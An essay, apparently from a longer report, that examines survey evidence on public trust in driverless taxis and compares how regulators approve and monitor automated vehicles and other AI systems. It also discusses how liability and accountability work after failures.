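People felt least safe from accidents in driverless taxis, although the difference from Uber or Lyft could be due to chance. They felt safer from harassment and crime in driverless taxis than in anything except private cars. Women accounted for almost all of this advantage over Uber and Lyft, with 21% feeling safe from harassment in a driverless taxi compared with 13% with a human driver.

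There is less evidence on what people actually choose. Waymo was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs, yet only 5% of LABarometer's respondents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, compared with 28% for Uber or Lyft. When YouGov asked 1,002 Americans to make a hypothetical choice between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, at the same price and convenience, 78% picked the human driver. YipitData (2026) examined actual receipts and found that 268 Waymo customers took more taxi rides of all kinds in early 2026 than a year before, while people who had never tried Waymo took fewer. But these customers were unusually heavy early users, so they don't represent the public.

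People's opinions and their choices can even move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of the company declined during 2026 while their willingness to consider using it rose. This may be because anyone who follows the news can form an impression of Waymo, but people seriously consider a taxi service only once it reaches their city. In the May survey, too, 36% had ridden in a driverless car or would probably or definitely want to, about five times the share who thought one safer than an average driver. Many of them would evidently accept what they see as a small extra risk for novelty or convenience.

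People's demands of regulators are clearer. In the same YouGov survey, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less, while 31% supported allowing driverless taxis in their own town and 51% opposed it. Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and want the companies to answer for what their cars do, according to *Poll* (Ardary, 2026). These views are consistent. Airline passengers rely on aircraft without hesitation, and few of them would want the government to stop certifying aircraft.

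In a January survey of 5,168 British adults by YouGov (2026), 62% said fully driverless cars should not be allowed on British roads, though few can have ridden in one there. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy. Across 31 countries, however, Ipsos (2026) found that 36% of people would feel safe in a self-driving car and 36% would not. Crash records can hardly explain such large differences between countries, since many of the people surveyed have no driverless cars operating nearby.

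### Candidate causes

Vivid accidents are the best-supported cause of sudden drops in trust. AAA's measure of fear of self-driving cars rose ten points in the months when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. It was still at 71% in a later survey, and AAA blamed recent high-profile accidents, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* on Cars.com. By 2022 it had dropped to 55%, which suggests that the shock wears off. Accidents cannot be the whole explanation, because fear rose even more in 2023 without a comparably famous crash beforehand.

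Companies tend to favor *lack of experience* as the explanation, because more rides would fix it. In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. But the people who book rides are those who were already comfortable. People who live among the cars but didn't choose to ride offer a more informative comparison. In 2024, the consumer research firm J.D. Power measured confidence at 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20% among non-riders in the general population. InsideEVs reports a similar gap among parents. Where Waymo operates, 30% would let their children ride in robotaxis, alone or accompanied, compared with 12% elsewhere. Those cities probably differ from the rest of the country in other ways, so familiarity may explain only part of the gap.

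Even if riding in driverless cars does create trust, a rider's own experience is weak evidence of their safety. On Waymo's benchmark, average human drivers have an injury crash about once in 265,000 miles, so someone who took a hundred five-mile trips with them would have a 99.8% chance of avoiding one. If driverless cars were ten times as dangerous, she would still have a 98% chance. From a hundred smooth rides, she could learn that the car doesn't alarm its passengers, but almost nothing about whether it is safer than a taxi driver. Most riders would come to trust a fleet with a terrible safety record in the same way.

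*Loss of control* is a plausible explanation for the distrust because people overrate their own driving. In an AAA survey reported by Fortune (2018), 73% considered themselves better than average. YouGov's May survey allows a rough test, since it asked people to compare the safety of a driverless car with that of a car they drive themselves and one driven by an average person. It found that 72% thought their own driving was safer than the driverless car, and 65% thought an average person's was. Most of the distrust therefore does not depend on people's opinion of their own skill.

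People also accept some machines that take control away from them. The AAA Foundation found that between 2019 and 2025 drivers grew more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains but less comfortable with robotaxis. This could be a sensible judgement about the operating domain, since a train on its own track doesn't encounter cyclists. People also distinguish by weather and by what the vehicle is carrying. In the YouGov survey of 1,002 Americans, 29% said they would be comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather. J.D. Power found in 2026 that 54% had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% for transporting children.

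People seem to miss having somebody in charge. In a 2025 survey of 8,000 American voters by the market research firm Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report (EVIR), the biggest concerns were the lack of human judgement and the absence of a person if something went wrong, according to Molla. In YouGov's May survey, 49% named the lack of human assistance as a disadvantage of driverless taxis.

*Distrust of companies* exists, but it is harder to show that it puts people off riding. A survey of 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority in June 2026 found that only 17% trusted driverless-car companies a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse personal data. Fortune (2026) cites a Pew poll in which nearly six in ten Americans had an unfavourable view of Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is Waymo's best-known rival. AI firms in general are among the most distrusted of the 198 categories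 that the pollster Morning Consult tracks. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) notes that trust in them is falling even as more people use their products, so distrust of a company may not predict what its customers will do.

The remaining possible explanation is that people hold machines to a higher standard than human drivers. If so, they would reject a car that crashed as rarely as a human driver, or even somewhat less often, because a death caused by a machine seems worse. These polls cannot test this explanation because most people who refuse to ride believe the car is more dangerous than a human driver, so they would refuse even if they held both to the same standard. A test would need people who accept that the car is safer and still refuse to ride.

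### If the cars were safe

EVIR came close to such a test in March 2026, when it surveyed 2,081 people about robotaxis. When asked whether they would ride in one, 53% said no. When told to assume robotaxis were completely safe, 42% still said they never would, according to Hawkins, in *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis*. The two questions had slightly different answer options, so the 11-point difference only roughly measures the effect of assuming safety.

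hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that 48% of respondents would rather pay more for a human driver than take a cheaper robotaxi. When the robotaxi was both cheaper and guaranteed to be safe, 32% would still choose the human. About two thirds of the preference for a human driver therefore remained despite the guarantee.

Many respondents probably did not accept the premise that the car was "guaranteed to be safe". Someone who hears this may wonder who is giving the guarantee, and her answer then measures her opinion of guarantees. A real crash figure, a certification label or a summary of an assurance case would raise the same suspicion, perhaps to different degrees. A label is quick to read, but its value depends on the organisation behind it. A crash figure is more specific, but "82% fewer injury crashes" means little to someone who suspects the company of choosing a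 favourable comparison. A summary of the assurance case could specify the weather and roads it covers and the doubts that remain. Disclosing those doubts might lower trust among readers who had assumed there were none, which would be an improvement if they had trusted the car too much.

General knowledge about the technology has had little visible effect on trust. Pavlov (2026), in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*, reports from the J.D. Power study that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while confidence stayed flat. These results are a reason to doubt that explaining the technology builds trust. They leave open whether showing people the safety record would, because someone can define full automation without knowing how often the cars crash.

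### A mistaken public, or a different question

One reading of the surveys is that the public misjudges how safe driverless cars are. The best available evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than an average driver on the city streets where they operate, but Americans say by nine to one that an average driver is safer than a driverless car. Some respondents live where it snows or were thinking of another company, and they have good reason to be unsure. But only 15% said they were not sure, and a majority confidently gave an answer that the data do not support for any company whose crash rate is known. The mistake could delay cars that would prevent serious injuries, so it seems worth correcting, preferably through an organisation with nothing to sell, such as the insurers' institute IIHS.

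The other reading is that people worry about things that crash rates do not measure. In YouGov's May survey, job losses and technical malfunctions were the most commonly cited disadvantages of driverless taxis, at 59% each, while 40% cited confusion over liability after an accident. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses are what people in Britain fear most. A University of California San Diego study of a survey from late 2021 found that most Americans were already worried about lost jobs and that many expected greater inequality (HealthDay, 2026).

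People also consider what they would gain by accepting the risk. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) found that the most common answer among UK adults was that driverless cars offer no benefits. Anyone who believes that has no reason to accept even a very small risk. In J.D. Power's survey, 30% of Americans said automated vehicles would never be valuable to them.

Crash rates don't capture every safety concern. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports that federal regulators are investigating numerous cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses. A parent can reasonably object to this before a child has been hurt, even if the crash rate is low. The Autopian points out that total crashes can also rise while the rate per mile falls. If cars are 20% safer but their convenience leads to 30% more driving, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). This is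 unlikely to happen with cars as safe as Waymo's, which have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile. Total driving would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes increased.

Each reading seems true of different people, or of the same person on different points. As far as anyone can tell, the public is wrong about relative crash rates, and the EVIR answers suggest that correcting the error would win over a sizeable minority of those who now refuse, but probably not most of them. A campaign that treated every objection as ignorance would repeat the mistake officials made with England's care.data project, when they treated specific objections as a general lack of trust.

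The distinction also matters for what a company puts in its safety case. Londoners' most common concern, named by 48%, was whether the cars could respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. Engineers can test that and publish the results. They could do the same for how the cars behave around school buses and how long a stranded passenger waits before a person answers. But a safety case cannot resolve taxi drivers' concerns about how they will earn a living.

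### A study to tell them apart

The two readings predict different outcomes if people come to believe that the cars are safe. Researchers could test them by working with a company about to open in a new city and randomly assigning several thousand residents to groups before the launch. One group would get no information. Other groups would get an independent crash figure, a certification label, or a one-page summary of the assurance case. Another group would be told nothing about crashes, but would learn who pays after an accident, how to reach a human during a ride, and what the company does with personal data.

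All participants would then answer YouGov's question about which car is safer, say how much regulation they want, and receive a voucher for a free ride. Voucher use would be the most important result, because it measures reliance instead of opinion.

| | If people are miscalibrated | If they have other concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The crash figure changes beliefs about safety | Yes | Yes |
| The crash figure increases rides | Yes | Hardly |
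| Answers about liability, help and data increase rides | Hardly | Yes |

If the crash figure did not even change people's beliefs, the problem would be its source, and the researchers could repeat the test with the figure attributed to a different organisation. Each group would need about 1,100 people for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in voucher use from 20% to 25%.

The study should also check that the information helps people tell safe companies from unsafe ones, rather than just making them more willing to ride. Researchers could show separate groups a fictional company with a bad record, using the same three formats, and ask whether they would ride in its cars. A good format would lower trust in that company as well as raise it in a safe one. A label that made both companies look equally attractive would be advertising, and regulators would be wise to keep it off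 the cars.

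## What regulators accept, and who answers when a system fails

People who refuse to ride in driverless cars still share the streets with them, so regulators have to decide on their behalf whether the cars are safe enough. Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices all want reports after approval as well as evidence before it, because that evidence might turn out to be wrong. Somebody would still need to be responsible even if the evidence were perfect, because a car that crashes exactly as often as its safety case predicts will still injure people, and they may want money, an explanation or an admission of fault.

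### Rules for driverless cars

Under Europe's system of type approval, a national authority examines a vehicle design once, and the manufacturer may then sell every vehicle built to it. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* extended type approval to fully automated vehicles. It suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as a guide to acceptable risk. It also came with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type, according to recitals published by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. A March 2026 amendment began to lift the limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

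In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to the forum's session reports, collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service. Manufacturers will have to submit the safety case once the rules take effect, probably in early 2027.

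In addition to type approval, Great Britain will require the transport secretary to decide, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft Statement of Safety Principles that will guide this decision. Vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than average human driving.

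The draft has ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and staying within the operating domain, but no target crash rate. The government gives sensible reasons for leaving one out. Early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and the transport secretary cannot know a car's crash record before authorising it. Officials therefore propose to judge how each car drives, as a driving examiner would. They reason that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars as a group will be as safe as such drivers.

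In an assurance case, that step would need a side-claim that cars which behave well in the test have no other dangerous faults. This is roughly true of people, because an examiner can assume that a learner who notices cyclists today will recognise them tomorrow. A neural network may drive well for a week and then fail on a scene that no human would find difficult. According to the consultation, automated vehicles may introduce different risks. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the trade body ITS UK supports the principles but wants objective metrics and clear requirements for evidence.

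### Aircraft and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper on machine learning, which it last revised in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist a human or work alongside one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Like DO-178C, it uses a checklist of objectives, in this case for the data, the training and the finished model. Where an applicant cannot explain a model well enough, EASA expects other measures to limit the risk. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness.

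The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed a different problem, how to regulate AI devices that may change after approval. Since 2022, American law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each change must pass, and the risks. For the stroke tool, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that the tool still finds 95% of strokes and raises no more false alarms than before. If an update passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. The FDA reviews the tests in advance but relies on the manufacturer to run them honestly.

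| Rules | Evidence before approval | Assurance case? | Who judges | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on driverless cars | Safety concept, scenario tests, audit of safety management | Not as such | A national authority | Manufacturer reports to the authority |
| UN regulation on driverless cars | Simulation, track and road tests, audit of safety management | Yes | A national authority | Monitoring and incident reports |
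| British authorisation (draft) | Signs of careful and competent driving | Through type approval under the UN rules | The transport secretary | Yearly public report on the fleet |
| EASA's concept paper | Checks on data, training and the finished model | No, a list of objectives | EASA | Recorded data and continuing safety assessment |
| FDA change plan | Permitted changes, tests and risks | No | The FDA judges the plan, the company each update | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |

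The UN's car rules require an assurance case for AI, but aviation, which has the strictest reliability target, does not. Aviation has a decades-long record of certified software that worked. Car regulators have no comparable record for driverless cars and no agreed tests, so they ask the manufacturer to explain why its own tests are enough.

### A laboratory on the road

Magnus Eriksson, of Lund University, thinks European regulators have not worked out how to approve a car whose behaviour they cannot fully inspect. The sociologist Jenna Burrell described three reasons algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people cannot read code, and learned systems work in ways that even specialists struggle to follow. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, adds that some behaviour emerges only when a car meets other people on real streets.

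He finds that the EU regulation responds by limiting where the cars may drive, testing the behaviour of the whole car instead of the workings of its parts, and shifting much of the testing to public roads and the period after sale. Approval therefore never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators and companies keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards, and the public become subjects in an experiment that does not end.

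The regulation's guide figure of no more than one death per ten million hours supports him. To show with 95% confidence that a type of car meets it, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. If the company registered the maximum of 1,500 cars at the start of each year and each drove 12 hours a day, the fleet would drive about 6.6 million hours in the first year and reach a total of 30 million during the third. Until then, nobody could tell from the death record whether the car met the standard under which it was sold.

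The best reply is that no regulator could have resolved the uncertainty beforehand, and that refusing approval until someone does would keep people exposed to human drivers, who also impose risks on others without asking. Airliners became safe largely through experience in service. Regulators can limit the harm while they learn, and the cap on registrations does this. If a car were ten times as dangerous as the guide figure, the first year's fleet would be expected to kill about seven people. That is terrible, but a regulator would almost certainly notice. An uncapped fleet of 100,000 equally dangerous cars would be expected to kill more than 400.

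This seems to me a good defence of gradual introduction, but making it means accepting Eriksson's description. If the roads are a laboratory, the public can fairly ask for the protections expected in one. Drug trials have independent monitors, rules for stopping early and, above all, consent. Pedestrians cannot opt out of the streets, so the other protections matter more. Britain's draft is weak here because it sets no numerical target, so nobody can say in advance what crash record would count as failure.

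### Twelve approvals, one set of tests

A dispute over Tesla shows what happens when one authority relies on another's judgement. The system Tesla sold as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and is legally responsible. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve it.

Tesla needed exemptions from the existing rules. In the slides *ADAS L2 developments* (2026), Gouweleeuw and Mostert of RDW explain that some new systems use one large learned model to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. Engineers cannot always hold such a model to fixed limits, and it may behave differently when they repeat a test. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law permits exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer proves that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules require.

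RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, over 1,000 test runs, and RDW's own review of Tesla's statistics. RDW has also required monthly reports instead of yearly ones. But RDW says it cannot disclose everything, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for evidence that the system makes roads safer than compulsory features such as automatic braking already do.

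Outsiders can compare only RDW's conclusions, which have changed. When it announced the approval, RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". Its later explanation says "at least as safe". RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents", but it does not define the term. That distance is too short to show much about the risk of death. At the 2013 American death rate, one would expect 0.16 deaths over that distance, and a system with five times that rate would still have had a 44% chance of causing none.

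Other countries could accept the Dutch approval or wait for an EU vote. By September, five had accepted it without doing any tests themselves, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that by late November, twelve of the 27 members, including the Netherlands, allowed the system. The countries that relied on RDW's tests would have missed any flaw that RDW missed, so twelve approvals may be less reassuring to a driver than they seem. The UN rules on driverless cars also let one authority rely on another's approval. When Switzerland asked whether the rules' competence requirements also bind an authority that accepts another's approval, Britain's representative answered that they bind only the authority that grants it.

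Sharing the work is sensible, since 27 authorities would gain little from each repeating 3,000 hours of tests. Sharing is safer when other authorities can challenge the result, as some did here. In emails described in Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026), Nordic regulators raised concerns about speeding, icy roads and drivers' ability to bypass measures against phone use. The approved system could exceed speed limits by up to 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved Tesla's request in November to cut the margin to 10%. Tesla also renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany's transport minister called the old name misleading.

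France refused Tesla's assisted-driving system in July but now says it will vote for it on 15 December (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE*). EU-wide approval needs 15 countries with 65% of the population. Whatever the result, the countries that objected have already improved the system more visibly than those that simply accepted the certificate.

Estonia's reason for accepting Tesla's supervised self-driving technology is less convincing. An official there said that speeding remained a concern but that the driver keeps ultimate responsibility, according to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*. Holding drivers responsible does not make them attentive. Popa describes American owners who defeat the monitoring camera with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. RDW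 says that the American and European versions are not comparable. That may be true of the software, but it is less clear that European drivers would behave differently.

### After a failure

After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company faced nearly every measure a regulator can take. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. A year later it admitted filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, which was for the false report and not for the way the car drove. Incident reporting, recall and permit suspension all worked, but only after someone was badly hurt.

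After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable despite its weak safety culture, and the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, Gless and Ligeti (2023) argue that EU lawmakers have concentrated on technical standards and neglected criminal law, and they propose a way to allocate liability when an automated car causes serious harm. This neglect matters because prosecutors find it easier to blame the person in the seat than to assign blame for a decision that many people made over several years.

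Rules on compensation are further advanced. In Britain, if a car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer must pay the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a defect caused them harm, but not that the company was negligent. A court can presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

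In American medical law, regulatory approval can also make a manufacturer less answerable for harm. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that when a device has passed the FDA's most demanding review, patients generally cannot sue under state law by arguing that the approved design was unsafe. The reasoning is that a jury should not overrule experts who weighed the risks for everyone. An injured patient may therefore lose her case because of evidence the FDA accepted years earlier, before anyone has to explain what happened to her. Most AI devices reach the market by less demanding routes, where such claims are easier to bring.

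On some philosophical accounts, trust requires a party who can answer for a broken commitment. Insurance, accident investigation and litigation each supply part of this. An insurer pays compensation but doesn't have to explain the failure. Air accident investigators explain it, but they aim to prevent future accidents and avoid assigning blame, partly so that people will talk to them honestly. Courts can assign blame, though many claims end in private settlements. An injured person may go through all three processes without anyone taking responsibility for the decision and admitting it was wrong.

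English health care comes closer, because hospitals have had a legal duty of candour since 2014. They must tell a patient about a serious safety incident, explain what they know and apologise. A hospital can comply with a guarded letter, so the duty cannot guarantee sincerity. But it gives the patient with the missed stroke a right to an account from the organisation she depended on, and vehicle regulators could require something similar.

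### What the assurance case adds to the record

An assurance case can make it easier to establish who is responsible for a failure because it records each claim, who made it, the evidence for it, and who accepted it. If Uber had written down that its operators would stay attentive, investigators could have asked who approved that claim and whether that person had seen the recordings. Britain's 2024 Act gives such records legal force by making it a crime for a company to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold relevant information. In some circumstances, a named individual also commits the offence.

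The same record could make people less candid. Under Assurance 2.0, engineers are meant to record every doubt, including those they decide to tolerate. After a crash, a claimant's lawyer would treat the residual doubts as proof that the company knew of the risk. A cautious company might then discourage its engineers from recording doubts, or have lawyers rewrite them until they contain very little information. The safety case would become a defence prepared in advance, as happened to some extent with the Nimrod.

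Britain's offence of withholding information helps, because a company takes a legal risk if it leaves out a known doubt. Courts and regulators could go further by being more lenient when engineers recorded a doubt and investigated it properly than when they hid it. That would not excuse a bad decision. A company that recorded the risk of inattentive operators and then removed the second operator should have a harder time in court, and the record would show who made the choice.

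### Experience that would settle the question

The UN rules will soon produce many approvals based on safety cases, and regulators could learn from them whether evidence gathered before approval is nearly enough on its own. For every recall, restriction or suspension, they could publish whether the safety case had identified the fault, and whether monitoring or an injury first revealed it. If the faults that safety cases miss are rare and minor, regulators could rely more on approval. If they are common, regulators will have to rely heavily on monitoring and will need the power and staff to act quickly on the results.

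Regulators could also measure the risk of relying on another country's judgement by having a second authority re-examine a random sample of approvals without seeing the first authority's conclusions. If the second authority examined 29 approvals and found no serious flaws, regulators could be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten approvals had a serious flaw that it could detect. If it found a few, regulators would have a strong reason to stop counting accepted certificates as separate assessments.

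Neither study would show whether people need someone to answer to them. To test that, researchers could follow people injured by automated systems, comparing those who received only money with those who also received an explanation from a named person at the company. They could ask both groups whether they considered the matter closed and whether they would ride in the car or accept the tool again. If the explanation made no difference, prompt payment and good monitoring might be all the accountability most people want. If it made a large difference, no amount of evidence gathered before approval could replace it.
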